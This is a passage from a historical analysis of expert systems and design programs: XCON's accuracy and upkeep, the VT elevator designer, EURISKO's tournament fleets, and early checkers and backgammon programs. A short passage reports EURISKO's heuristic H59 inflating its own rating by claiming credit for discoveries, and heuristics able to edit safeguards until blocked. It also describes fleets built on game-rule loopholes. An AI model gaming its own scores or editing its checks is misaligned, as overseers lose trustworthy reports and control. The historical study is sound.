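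The very low rejection rate in the reviews between the test and May is harder to explain. After May, Digital extended R1 to all its assembly plants in the United States, so new people were judging its work. The average order contained more components, and in October R1 began to configure a second model, the VAX-11/750. McDermott and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon had also rewritten the program by June, so for most of the period the plants were using a different version from the one the experts had tested. McDermott blamed R1's inexperience rather than the rewrite.

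An order is also a hard test because everything in it has to be right. If one component description in 200 is wrong, and the errors are spread at random, a typical order of 90 components has a 64 percent chance (0.995⁹⁰) of containing none of them. Errors in the database could therefore spoil more than a third of all orders. For 90 percent of orders to be free of these errors, no more than about one description in 850 could be wrong, even if all the rules were perfect.

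The forms record only problems that somebody noticed and took the trouble to report. A supervisor would probably notice a missing cable, but might not notice that a workable layout used one more cabinet than it needed. The engineer who decided which complaints were misunderstandings was also responsible for the database, so he was partly judging his own work. As with the 1979 test, there is no matching count of errors by technical editors, so the 40 percent figure doesn't show that R1 was worse than the people it replaced.

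### When the plant didn't want a complete order

About a fifth of the orders that reached the plants were incomplete. For example, a customer might have ordered a disk drive without the controller it needed. R1 added whatever was missing, which McDermott regarded as one of the main reasons for building the program. He was shocked in July 1980 when a plant manager mentioned that this feature made R1 less useful.

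When a plant received an incomplete order, such as a disk drive without a controller, it assembled the parts it could and asked the customer about the others. The customer might want the controller added, or might want the drive shipped separately as a spare. R1's diagram included the controller even though nobody had bought it, so the technicians couldn't build from the diagram.

The solution was to configure such orders twice. On the first pass R1 added the missing parts and noted which of the customer's components had needed them. On the second it left those components out and configured the rest. The plant then had one diagram showing what was missing and another it could use immediately. The change took less than a month of one person's time and added about 50 rules.

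The six experts would have had no reason to mark the original behaviour as a mistake, because R1 produced a completed order, as its builders had asked. The behaviour also didn't fit any of the five classes of problem. The test checked R1 against a specification that was itself wrong.

Some customers who ordered many nearly identical systems also wanted them arranged to suit a particular use, but R1 assumed typical use for every machine. It also assumed that every computer would stand in a straight line in an endlessly long room. This was tolerable in a plant, where nobody knew the customer's floor plan, but R1 couldn't always work out the exact length of a cable as a result. Digital planned to move the program into sales offices, where staff could ask about the room, so Carnegie Mellon added a proper floor-layout capability.

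R1 was also becoming slower. Larger orders raised the average computer time per order from two and a half minutes to four, and the second pass raised it to five. Digital then moved R1 from an older machine to a VAX, and the average rose to 15 minutes, although the company wanted less than two. By 1981 a faster version of the rule language was nearly ready, and timing studies suggested that it would cut the time per order to about a minute and a half.

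### How many rules XCON had

R1 grew from about 500 rules in June 1980 to 850 in December. Only about 100 of the new rules supplied knowledge that the problem forms had shown to be missing. The other 250 extended the program's work to include the second pass, customers' special requirements and floor layouts.

Accounts of XCON, as Digital called the program, give very different rule counts for later years, mostly because they describe different dates. Popular histories often say that it "eventually" had 2,500 rules. *R1 And Beyond*, an article by Polit, a Digital employee, gives the same number for a system that was still growing. The article is an edited 1983 conference talk printed in an issue dated Winter 1985, so the count is probably older than the publication date suggests. kube-dojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned history, gives figures for 1982 and 1983 from *R1 Revisited*,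 a 1984 paper by Judith Bachant of Digital and McDermott. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports 6,200 rules after seven years. The highest count is in the University of Auckland's course notes *Configuring the Computer System*, which cite a 1989 paper by two members of Digital's team.

| Date | Rules | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
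| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after rewriting | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| about 1981 | 1,000 | Polit |
| 1982 | 2,000 | kube-dojo |
| probably 1983 | 2,500 | Polit |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | kube-dojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |
| September 1988 | 10,129 | University of Auckland |

In this order the counts are consistent, except for the final jump of nearly 4,000 rules in little more than a year. Digital was rewriting XCON in a new language at the time, so the last figure may be a count of a different kind of rule.

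The 1980 rewrite shows why a rule count is a poor measure of knowledge. The new version had a third fewer rules but could do more. The team removed about 100 rules that tested whether a subtask was finished, because the tests turned out to be unnecessary. Another 50 had fetched extra facts about components, and a better way of storing the facts made them redundant. The team removed about 150 more by merging duplicates and simplifying R1's methods, and added 50. Half of the new rules replaced ordinary program code for two subtasks. McDermott had used that code after the experts assured him, again mistakenly, that they had left nothing out.

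### The cost of keeping up

Bringing R1 to the point where Digital could use it took less than one person-year. Digital then created a group to look after it, which had 12 people in its first year. One managed the group, five maintained and extended the rules, three collected data on components, and three worked on how the plants and other departments used the program. New maintainers needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. According to Polit, about a year passed before the group could take over from Carnegie Mellon, and even then it needed a lot of help.

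Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. When Digital introduced XSEL, a related program that helped sales staff choose components, XCON's maintainers had no time to maintain it, and the company had to train more people. It later set up a formal programme, with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship, to train people to support expert systems rather than to become researchers.

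kube-dojo describes former technical editors becoming mentors who reviewed XCON's output and reported its faults. Digital still needed people who understood configuration, but fewer of them spent their time configuring. A fair account of what XCON achieved has to include their work, because the accuracy that Digital measured was partly theirs.

Soloway and colleagues report that about half of XCON's rules changed every year. XCON had 6,200 rules, so about 3,100 changed each year, or 60 a week. Digital kept introducing new processors, disk drives and cabinets, and each one could make a correct rule incomplete. Most of the changes can't have been corrections of mistakes, or XCON would hardly have been usable.

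McDermott had worried in 1981 that Digital might not accept a program that would always make mistakes. He thought its supporters still saw it as an ordinary program, which by definition has no bugs once it is finished. "When experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead," he wrote. XCON would also make mistakes because of the rate of change. Even if its maintainers had made every rule correct on one day, some would have been out of date within a week.

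### One rule with fourteen conditions

Soloway and colleagues considered XCON's performance satisfactory, but wrote that the program was becoming harder to change. One of its rules, which the University of Auckland prints in full, helps explain why. It uses 14 conditions and five actions to put a certain type of removable disk drive in the top space of a disk cabinet and record the drive's connection to a controller.

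Some of the conditions are based on engineering facts. The drive has to go at the top of the cabinet, for instance, so that people can change the disk. Others check that XCON hasn't already connected the drive or its controller. Three conditions only control when the rule applies. XCON must first have configured all the drives on another kind of connection, then configured any drives of the same type whose controllers are closer to the processor, and filled the disk spaces in another type of cabinet.

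Suppose Digital introduces a new cabinet that should be filled before this one. Someone has to write rules for the new cabinet and also add a fifteenth condition to this old rule, so that it applies only once the new cabinet is full. The old rule doesn't mention the new cabinet, so it is easy to miss. One of the rule's existing conditions lists five VAX models to which it doesn't apply. If Digital launches a sixth such model and nobody adds it to the list, XCON will apply the rule to that model by mistake. The bookshelf program described earlier had the same problem when the carpenter added a rule for damp rooms, but there were only four rules to check.

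Digital developed a rule language called RIME to make such changes easier, and in 1987 was using it to write XCON's successor. Soloway and colleagues assessed how much easier the new version might be to maintain, but they didn't yet have years of experience with RIME to report. RIME probably didn't remove the difficulty altogether. The 14-condition rule comes from a version of XCON written in a language derived from OPS5 (the rule language of the 1980 rewrite), and that language was probably RIME.

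Engineers at AT&T drew lessons from XCON when they built PROSE, which configured telephone equipment. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (1993), write that XCON's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so Digital divided the rules into modules and let each maintainer specialise. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as Digital's. The maintainers also couldn't choose when to update the program, because nobody could use it to order a new product until they did.

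PROSE kept nearly all its product knowledge in one place, in a form that described valid products without saying in which order to build them. For example, one type of equipment shelf has seven slots, which circuit packs for carrying signals share with packs for monitoring them. PROSE stored the constraint as

signal packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs

In PROSE, an order with three monitoring packs can have at most four signal packs. This constraint applies whether the program is generating a configuration or checking one that a customer has drawn up, and adding a new type of cabinet elsewhere in the product doesn't affect it. PROSE could also detect some contradictions in its own knowledge before anybody used it.

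Before PROSE, staff generally took 7 to 14 days to get specifications for one of these products to the factory. Wright and colleagues say that PROSE could deliver a valid order "at the push of a button". The comparison is useful because it measures the delay the company wanted to reduce. But the manual figure covered the whole process, so a fair comparison would also count the time people spent preparing PROSE's input and updating its knowledge.

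### Accuracy and savings

Popular histories say that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95 to 98 percent. That would be a large improvement on 1980, and it is plausible after several years of steady corrections. But an accuracy figure means little without knowing what counted as an error. Accuracy calculated from the 1980 forms ranged from 60 to 76 percent for the same eight months, depending on whose errors were counted. Even at 97 percent accuracy, 2,400 of the 80,000 orders would have contained errors.

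The same histories usually say that XCON saved Digital $25 million a year through faster assembly, happier customers and fewer free parts for customers whose orders had contained mistakes. The University of Auckland says Digital claimed that XCON avoided errors costing $40 million a year, citing Barker and O'Connor (1989), *Expert systems for configuration at Digital*.

Both figures could be right. Digital was growing, and the $40 million estimate is probably a few years later. Barker and O'Connor's paper also covers a decade of work on a group of configuration systems, so the larger figure may include savings from XSEL and others as well as XCON. According to the Auckland notes, XCON cost many millions of dollars, but the notes don't include how Digital calculated the larger figure or whether it subtracted that cost.

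Estimates of this kind generally have the form

saving = N × (h − x) × c − m

where N is the number of orders a year, h and x are the shares of orders that people and the program get wrong, c is the average cost of a mistake, and m is the yearly cost of maintaining the program. Take 20,000 orders, an error rate of 3 percent for the program, $6,000 for each mistake and $5 million for maintenance (all invented figures). If people would have got 15 percent of the orders wrong, the program saves $9.4 million a year. If they would have got 30 percent wrong, it saves $27.4 million.

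The answer depends heavily on h, which is hard to measure once a program has taken over the work. By 1986 technical editors no longer configured most of Digital's orders by hand, and the products had changed a great deal since they stopped. Error rates from 1979 would probably understate the mistakes editors would have made on the more complicated machines of 1986. On the other hand, without XCON Digital might have trained its editors better or sold fewer options. The $25 million a year is therefore an estimate based on what would have happened without XCON, not a figure from the company's accounts.

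The estimated saving of $25 million a year seems plausible. If XCON processed 80,000 orders in about six years, it averaged about 13,000 a year, so the saving comes to less than $2,000 an order. That is small compared with the price of a VAX, and a few days' delay in installing one could easily have cost as much. Digital may have been wrong about the exact saving, but it kept paying for the maintenance group and invested in rewriting the program, so its managers clearly thought XCON was worth a lot of money.

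### VT and elevator design

Westinghouse, whose programs had designed transformers and motors in the 1950s, also made elevators. In the 1980s the Westinghouse Elevator Company designed them with an expert system called VT, short for "vertical transportation". McDermott helped develop VT, but it had to work quite differently from R1.

R1 rarely had to undo a decision, because it could usually wait until it had the information to make the right one. Marcus, Stout and McDermott (1988) explain that VT also postponed decisions when it could, but that many decisions in elevator design can't be postponed. The number of ropes, for example, depends on the weight they have to carry, but the ropes are part of that weight. VT therefore started with a plausible guess and refined it.

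Researchers call this method propose-and-revise. It has four steps:

1. Extend the design by calculating or guessing the next value.
2. Check each constraint as soon as the values it depends on are known.
3. If a constraint is broken, look up the fixes that specialists have listed for it, and apply the least undesirable one.
4. Recalculate everything that depends on the changed value, and continue.

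The specialists' knowledge is especially useful in the third step. A simple search program goes back to its most recent decision, which may have nothing to do with the problem. Suppose a program chooses the weight of the car, then makes ten other decisions with three options each, and finds that the car is too light. If it revises its decisions one at a time, starting with the latest, it could try 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations before it changes the weight. With a list of fixes, it can change the weight without trying those combinations first.

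Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. The car hangs from one end of a set of ropes and a counterweight from the other. The ropes pass over a grooved pulley, which moves them by friction. The car must carry 1,000 kg, and the counterweight is always 500 kg heavier than the empty car. There are two constraints:

- Grip: the counterweight must weigh no more than 1.30 times as much as the empty car, or the ropes may slip.
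- Pressure: the full car and the counterweight together must put no more than 1,200 kg on each rope, or the ropes will wear out the grooves.

The program proposes a 1,600 kg car and four ropes. The counterweight then weighs 2,100 kg, 1.31 times as much as the car, which breaks the grip constraint. The listed fix adds 100 kg of ballast to the car. The counterweight also becomes 100 kg heavier, and the ratio falls to 1.29.

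But the load on each rope now rises to 1,225 kg. The program can fix this by making the car 100 kg lighter or by adding a fifth rope, which requires a larger pulley. Specialists have marked the larger pulley as less desirable, so the program makes the car lighter, which breaks the grip constraint again.

| Step | Empty car | Ropes | Grip ratio (limit 1.30) | Load per rope (limit 1,200 kg) | Fix applied |
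| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,600 kg | 4 | 1.31, broken | 1,175 kg | add 100 kg |
| 2 | 1,700 kg | 4 | 1.29 | 1,225 kg, broken | remove 100 kg |
| 3 | 1,600 kg | 4 | 1.31, broken | 1,175 kg | add 100 kg |
| 4 | 1,700 kg | 4 | 1.29 | 1,225 kg, broken | and so on |

Smaller changes in weight wouldn't help. If the empty car weighs C kilograms, the grip constraint requires C + 500 ≤ 1.30C, so the car must weigh at least 1,667 kg. With four ropes, the pressure constraint requires 2C + 1,500 ≤ 4,800, so the car can weigh at most 1,650 kg, and no car can satisfy both constraints. With five ropes, the upper limit rises to 2,250 kg, and the 1,700 kg car puts 980 kg on each rope.

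The program could escape the loop by recording the designs it has tried. When step 3 produces the same design as step 1, the program would return to step 2 and use the less desirable fix. This is easy with two constraints, but a real elevator has many more, and a loop may pass through several of them before it returns to the start.

VT's developers used a second program, SALT, to help with this. SALT collected the specialists' knowledge, turned it into VT's knowledge base, and analysed it to assess whether VT was likely to reach a solution. In the example, this analysis could show that extra ballast improves grip but increases pressure, while a lighter car does the reverse. Before the problem occurred on a customer's order, the knowledge engineer could then ask the specialists what they do when both constraints are near their limits.

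Even when propose-and-revise finds a solution, that solution may not be the cheapest. Suppose one fix costs $200 but creates a problem that costs $3,000 to solve, while a $500 alternative creates no further problems. A program that always applies the least undesirable fix first will add $3,200 to the cost. An optimisation program would compare the complete designs and choose the $500 fix.

Other researchers studied these weaknesses on VT's elevator task. *Improving Competence by Integrating* (1996) analyses how a propose-and-revise program behaved on it and describes four algorithms that also use earlier designs. Starting from a similar finished elevator can avoid a long series of fixes. If the company had already built the 1,700 kg car with five ropes, a program that began with that design would satisfy both constraints immediately.

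Westinghouse's use of VT is evidence that engineers found its designs acceptable, since an elevator has to fit its building and carry its load. But a company may sensibly use a program that produces slightly worse designs than its engineers do, if the program is much faster. The abstract of Marcus and colleagues' paper describes VT's methods but doesn't compare its designs with engineers' work on cost, errors or time.

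VT later became a standard test problem for researchers who studied how to collect specialists' knowledge and reuse it in different programs. They could compare their methods more fairly because they all worked on the same task, starting from knowledge that specialists had supplied for a working system. But the test's constraints also came from VT, so if the specialists had set a limit too cautiously, a program could satisfy every constraint and still design an elevator that cost more than it should.

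## Contests: EURISKO and the game-playing programs

In a contest, the rules define success before anyone plays, and the program is compared with a human opponent who is trying to win. This avoids the years of argument over how to measure AlphaChip's performance, and the problem Digital had with XCON, when nobody was left doing the job by hand for comparison. Few design programs entered contests, but EURISKO did, and won with fleets of imaginary warships. Programs that played checkers and backgammon also beat people in well-publicised matches. All three wins were real, but people have exaggerated their importance.

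### How EURISKO worked

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began EURISKO in 1976 to fix a weakness in an earlier program, AM (Automated Mathematician). AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, such as trying a more general version of any concept that has few examples. It produced addition, multiplication and prime numbers. But Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that after about 200 discoveries the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10. Lenat had written the heuristics for sets, and they worked badly on numbers, so he designed EURISKO to improve its heuristics as it ran.

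EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as everything else, as records with labelled slots. Lenat's paper *EURISKO* includes the record for a weapon called an energy gun. One slot holds the gun's worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and another points to a separate record for its accuracy at short range. A heuristic's record had slots for its conditions, its actions and its own worth, so one heuristic could rewrite another. One heuristic proposed specialised versions of anything that was sometimes useful but sometimes only took up time. That was also true of the heuristic, so EURISKO applied the heuristic to itself and got a useful new variant.

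The warships were for Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which each player has a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. A ship has about 50 parameters, including its armour, engines and weapons. Lenat chose the game partly because most battles need little tactical skill, so the better design wins. He typed in 146 concepts from the rules, and EURISKO then repeated this cycle:

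1. Alter a fleet and simulate a battle, which took 2 to 30 minutes.
2. List the differences between the winner and the loser, and turn each into a possible design rule.
3. Drop any rule that earlier battles contradict.
4. If several rules are left, design fleets that each follow one rule and break the others, and simulate again.

In an invented example, small ships with thick armour beat large ships with thin armour. Either the size or the armour could be the reason, so EURISKO would match small ships with thin armour against large ships with thick armour. If the large ships won, it would keep the rule about armour and use it to limit later changes.

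The energy gun's worth fell from 500 to 100 because ships could carry enough armour to stop it. EURISKO also concluded more generally that the best value for a parameter is usually near, but not at, an extreme.

### The fleets of 1981 and 1982

Lenat started EURISKO with about 20 large, fairly fast ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had concluded from their computer model that a fleet like this was best, and most players brought one to the 1981 Origins tournament in San Mateo, California.

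EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships. Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025) gives the full list, which includes 75 identical slow ships built cheaply from hollowed-out asteroids. They had heavy armour and many small weapons. An enemy ship with one big gun could sink about one of them in each exchange of fire, so 20 such ships would have needed five exchanges to sink all 96 even if they took no losses themselves. Lenat describes how a typical battle went:

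| Exchanges of fire | Opponent's ships | EURISKO's ships |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |

Lenat had never played the game before. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing, and later opponents gave up after an exchange or two. These resignations are good evidence that the fleet was strong, since the players knew the rules well and wanted to win.

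The designs exploited the rules in ways that would make no sense in a real navy. When a ship's crew was hit, for instance, the rules cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 82 people became 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and the ship could still fight at full strength. Lenat said that EURISKO had found loopholes rather than principles of naval design, and that this was fine because the aim was to win the tournament. But a win of this kind is weak evidence that a program can do the job the game imitates. A program could fairly beat engineers in a tower-spotting contest because the rules left out the cost of foundations, and still design a line that no utility would want to build.

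The runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet, so at least one person had found much the same weakness in the rules, apparently without EURISKO. Lenat wrote that the win made EURISKO the top-ranked player in the United States, but Hobby Pages notes that there were three such tournaments that year and no play-off between the winners. EURISKO's fleet would probably have beaten those of the other two winners, which were conventional.

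The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a fleet that was nearly the reverse of the first, mostly very fast ships with no armour. This win is better evidence than the first, which could have come from one lucky loophole, because EURISKO's more general heuristics still worked after the organisers had closed the old loopholes. It had also won a regional tournament that February, two days after learning of a dozen rule changes. Short notice probably helped it, though. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules for the national event came out only about a week before, and the other players had to redesign their fleets in that week too, presumably without a machine that could simulate battles all night.

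According to Lenat, the organisers then said that they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, so he stopped.

### Sixty percent Lenat

Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO about 40%. Every morning he read the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and raised the worth of those he liked. He wrote that neither he nor the program could have won alone.

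Lenat's own choices mattered in the 1981 final. The opponent's ships were also heavily armoured, so EURISKO's usual advantage was smaller. But Lenat had brought a tiny, very agile ship that almost nothing could hit. He pointed out that if he was losing, this ship could hold the line alone while the rest withdrew for repairs, and the battle would then start again. The opponent surrendered. The idea for the ship came from a simulation in which a lifeboat outlasted the rest of its fleet. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons write in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* that EURISKO had not fully registered the lifeboat's value, but Lenat noticed it one morning and made sure to include one.

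The online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win* includes the argument that even 40 percent of the credit is probably too generous to EURISKO, because Lenat was promoting his software. On this view, Lenat won the tournament and used EURISKO for simulations that would have been tedious by hand. That seems a little harsh, since Lenat says he gave the program a conventional fleet to start from and it came up with all the unusual designs. But the split is only Lenat's estimate. A better one would need a run without the morning edits, or a run in which he had the simulator but none of EURISKO's heuristics, and he reports neither.

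EURISKO's ratings of its own heuristics were unreliable. One of its first new heuristics, H59, soon had a worth of 999, almost the maximum, and for a while nobody could see why. Whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. The heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard, so Lenat's group eventually had to block them from editing a small part of it. Tournament results are more reliable in this respect, because the entrants can't edit the scores.

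### Circuits in three dimensions

EURISKO's work on microcircuits is closer to real engineering. James Gibbons, an electrical engineer at Stanford, had helped develop a way of building chips in several layers, but hardly anyone knew how to design such chips. Lenat and colleagues represented a device as a block of small tiles of metal, insulator and three types of silicon. In the simplest switch, a metal tile lies on a "channel" tile that has a doped tile on each side. When the metal is at a high voltage, the channel connects the doped tiles.

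One of EURISKO's heuristics was to make good devices more symmetrical. When EURISKO applied this to the switch, it added a second metal tile underneath. The doped tiles were then connected when either piece of metal was at a high voltage, so the device computed logical OR. The team judged six of the first twelve devices from the guided search to be valuable. Gibbons had already invented one of them independently and used it in the first layered chip. Another, which the team called the JMOS cross, computed two logical functions at once, and Gibbons made it in the laboratory in April 1982.

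The cross worked, and EURISKO had matched an expert's idea at least once. The article doesn't compare the cross's speed or cost with those of a human design for the same purpose. The team admitted that the field had no experts yet, so there was hardly a human baseline to use.

The success rate Stefik and de Kleer reported for the search without heuristics, under one in a billion, needs correcting. At 0.9 seconds each, a billion devices would have taken 250,000 hours of computing. The team had used only thousands of hours, so it can't have measured that rate. Lenat and colleagues give the same figure in one place but one in 10,000 in another. By the second figure, the heuristics made each device 1,000 times as likely to be good. Each device took about 33 times as long to produce, so EURISKO still found good devices about 30 times as fast as the search without heuristics.

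The unguided search produced an odder proposal. EURISKO had introduced an error into its own code that made it treat the right-hand edge of a device as if it joined the left-hand edge upside down. It then reported a very compact memory cell. The cell would work if built on a Möbius strip, which has a half twist, but it wasn't worth manufacturing.

### Why AM and EURISKO seemed to work

The published descriptions of Lenat's programs left out a good deal, and tournament results don't show how a program won. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used Lenat's earlier program, AM, as an example of a wider fault in artificial intelligence research. They argued that people built large, impressive programs without clearly stating the theory, which gave other researchers little to build on. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure".

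Lenat had drafted a reply by October 1982, before their article appeared. He agreed with their general point but wished they had picked somebody else's program. He admitted that parts of his account had been sloppy. For example, his thesis listed over 240 separate heuristics, but he had merged many of them in the code, which contained about 150, some very large. He maintained that he had described AM's overall control method correctly and had left out only details about the rules. This was a significant concession, because the rules were supposed to be the source of AM's power.

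By then Lenat had a different explanation for that power. AM defined each concept with a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp. Its test for a "set of sets" checked that something was a set whose members were all sets. AM could replace the word "set" with "list" in this code and get another sensible concept. Lisp suits mathematics so well that small, almost blind changes to the code often produced real mathematics. Lenat wrote that this made AM's success look "much more like a fluke".

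Some heuristics took more than a page of Lisp, and almost any change made them useless. EURISKO made progress after Lenat spread each heuristic over many slots, so that the average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3 and small changes made sense. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown argued that success depends on a notation in which small changes are meaningful. If they were right, much of the credit belongs to the people who chose the notation. Their argument would also explain why EURISKO found no powerful new heuristics for mathematics, despite running for hundreds of hours.

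The explanation is plausible, but it came after the results were known. Lenat called part of the argument circular, because he had drawn his criteria for a suitable subject from the same successes and failures he then used them to explain. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University made a similar criticism of AM, calling it a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find the causes of its successes and failures. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, was kinder, noting that most researchers in the field never went back to explain their old programs. But Haase, who was building a successor to EURISKO at MIT, also wrote that AM's promise had not been fulfilled and that no automated super-mathematicians had followed.

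For decades nobody outside Lenat's circle could check EURISKO, and Lenat said he had kept no copy. He died in 2023. That November, a programmer found his old files in a public archive of Stanford's computers, where a password had protected them during his lifetime. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame, 2023) describes the find, which includes files related to Traveller. Another programmer got EURISKO running with almost no changes, and *EURISKO* (seveno4) gives instructions for running it.

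This shows that a working program existed, but it doesn't yet confirm the 40 percent figure. To confirm it, someone would have to repeat the fleet search under the 1981 rules, without Lenat's morning edits, and see whether it still leads from 20 large ships to 96 small ones. Neither programmer reports having done so.

### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that improved by playing thousands of games against itself. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's best players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account by Jonathan Schaeffer, who later led work on Chinook, a much stronger checkers program. Schaeffer found that Nealey had not been state champion at the time (he won the title in 1966) and had no tournament results to support calling him a master. IBM's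 *The games that helped AI evolve* now calls him a "self-described" master.

The win was a single game, and Chinook's analysis shows that neither side played it well. The position was even until Nealey gave up the last piece guarding his back row on his sixteenth move. Nine moves later the program made a bad mistake that gave him a chance to draw, but he missed it. Nealey had praised the machine for playing the ending "without one misstep".

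Samuel had arranged the game because the editors of a book wanted to print his program's best one. The later results were much worse:

| Year | Opponent | Won by program | Drawn | Lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | Nealey | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1963 | Nealey, by post | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 1966 | Walter Hellman, world champion | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1966 | Derek Oldbury, challenger | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Samuel's program drew five games with Nealey, which was respectable, but it was nowhere near the top players. People remembered the first game, though, and popular writers went on describing checkers as solved, or computers as unbeatable at it, into the 1970s. In 1992 Schaeffer asked a Canadian official why the national research council had refused to fund his checkers work, and the official asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years earlier.

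### BKG 9.8 and the dice

On July 15, 1979, in Monte Carlo, a program called BKG 9.8 beat Luigi Villa, who had just become world backgammon champion. It won 7–1 in a match to 7 points for a $5,000 prize. Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon, who wrote the program, nevertheless concluded in *Backgammon Computer Program Beats World Champion* (1980) that Villa was certainly the better player.

BKG 9.8 hardly looked ahead at all, because the dice create too many possibilities. There are 21 different rolls and about 20 ways to play each, or some 400 continuations for every turn. It scored each position it could move to with a formula:

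V = A₁F₁ + A₂F₂ + …

Each F measures a feature, such as how well a player's pieces block the opponent's, and each A sets how much that feature matters at the current stage of the game. Berliner made the A's change gradually because programs that switched abruptly between phases of a game would make bad moves to stay in the phase where their score was higher. This and other improvements made BKG 9.8 much stronger than its predecessor, against which it took just over 60 percent of the points.

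The match lasted only five games, of which the program won four. Backgammon players can double the stakes during a game, so a few wins can produce a lopsided score. The program also had luckier dice rolls. Berliner estimated that a good intermediate player would have about a one in three chance of beating a world-class player in a match this short. A program as good as Villa would have had a one in two chance, so the win was only 1.5 times as likely if BKG 9.8 was Villa's equal as if it was a good intermediate player. The program would have had to win eight such matches in a row for its results to be at least 20 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second (1.5⁸ is about 26).

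Villa may not have taken the match seriously at first. The organisers had put the program's terminal inside a remote-controlled robot that rolled about and bumped into things. Berliner thought the $5,000 at stake should have been enough to hold a champion's attention.

The moves are better evidence of the program's skill than the score, because there were many more moves than games. Villa had a real choice on 80 turns. Berliner later gave the program those positions, and it picked the same move 51 times. Of its other 29 choices, one was clearly better than Villa's and seven were clearly worse. Berliner left the remaining 21 for stronger players to judge.

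## Why the successes came in bursts, and how many systems lasted

Companies built thousands of expert systems in the 1980s, and the best follow-up survey suggests that most didn't last long. Unlike BKG 9.8, which had to beat Luigi Villa only once, an expert system in a company has to keep working for years while the products, the staff and the computers around it change.

### Counting the survivors

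Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, traced an important group of commercial expert systems from a 1987 catalogue by telephone and collected detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992 most of them fell into disuse or were abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. If the losses came at a steady rate, a system had about a 20 percent chance of going out of use in any one year (0.8⁵ is about a third).

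Many of the short-lived systems had met their technical and economic goals. The most important reasons they didn't last seemed to be managerial: users didn't accept the system, its developers left, the change from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities shifted. But some of these reasons could hide a weak program, since users may reject a system that gives poor advice, and a company is less likely to lose interest in one that earns a lot of money. It would also help to know how many ordinary business programs from 1987 were still running in 1992, since companies replace those too.

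The true survival rate was probably lower than a third, because catalogues over-represent successes. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) describes Gill's sample as systems initially reported as successes. *The Rise of the Expert Company* (Feigenbaum, 1988) lists expert systems in use, and its foreword compares information technology with the industrial revolution, so its list is unlikely to include failures.

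Counts of publications have the same problem. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, and 97 percent of the papers had appeared since 1986. Those dates show when people wrote about the systems, which could be years after they built them. A system in use when its developers wrote a paper may also have fallen out of use soon afterwards. At Gill's rate of loss, only a third of the systems running in 1988 would still have been running in 1993. Another survey, *Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management*, questioned 74 knowledge engineers, who had a professional interest in the technology.

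The published record probably omits most of the failures, but also some of the most valuable systems, because companies kept them secret. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in *Expert systems in UK business*, found that companies revealed less about a project the closer it came to giving them a competitive advantage. The people they visited talked mostly about their simplest systems. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, a memoir, an industry analyst recalls a United Airlines employee telling a small conference in 1984 that a pricing system was earning the airline over $100 million a year. The analyst assumed the employee had misspoken, and the airline didn't let anyone discuss the system in public again for a long time.

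Most working systems were small, according to estimates from the time. Butler Cox Foundation (1987), a British research service for computer managers, found few successful large systems but many small ones with real business benefits. Four years earlier, it had called the technology too immature for most uses. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the most experienced British companies had 8 to 12 systems in operation, and that some well-known companies had none. The newsletter editor Paul Harmon estimated in Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) that several hundred medium-sized to large systems and several thousand smaller ones were working in the United States. He described the newsletter's method as "less than scientific".

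### Working systems and prototypes in civil engineering

*Survey of the State-of-the-Art Expert/Knowledge Based Systems in Civil Engineering* (Kim, Maher and colleagues, 1986) separates working systems from plans more carefully than most. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers surveyed about 200 universities and 80 companies for the US Army, and about 120 universities and 20 companies replied. Only 33 of the 140 respondents were actively developing expert systems.

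In the survey's chapter on construction, Raymond Levitt of Stanford counted a system as operational only if people other than its developers used it routinely. He listed five:

| System | Job | Details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weld diagnosis | finding out why a weld failed | some modules were unfinished |
| PUMP PRO | diagnosing faults in pumps | several hundred rules |
| Vibration analysis | diagnosing faults in rotating machinery | over 100 rules, 18 possible causes |
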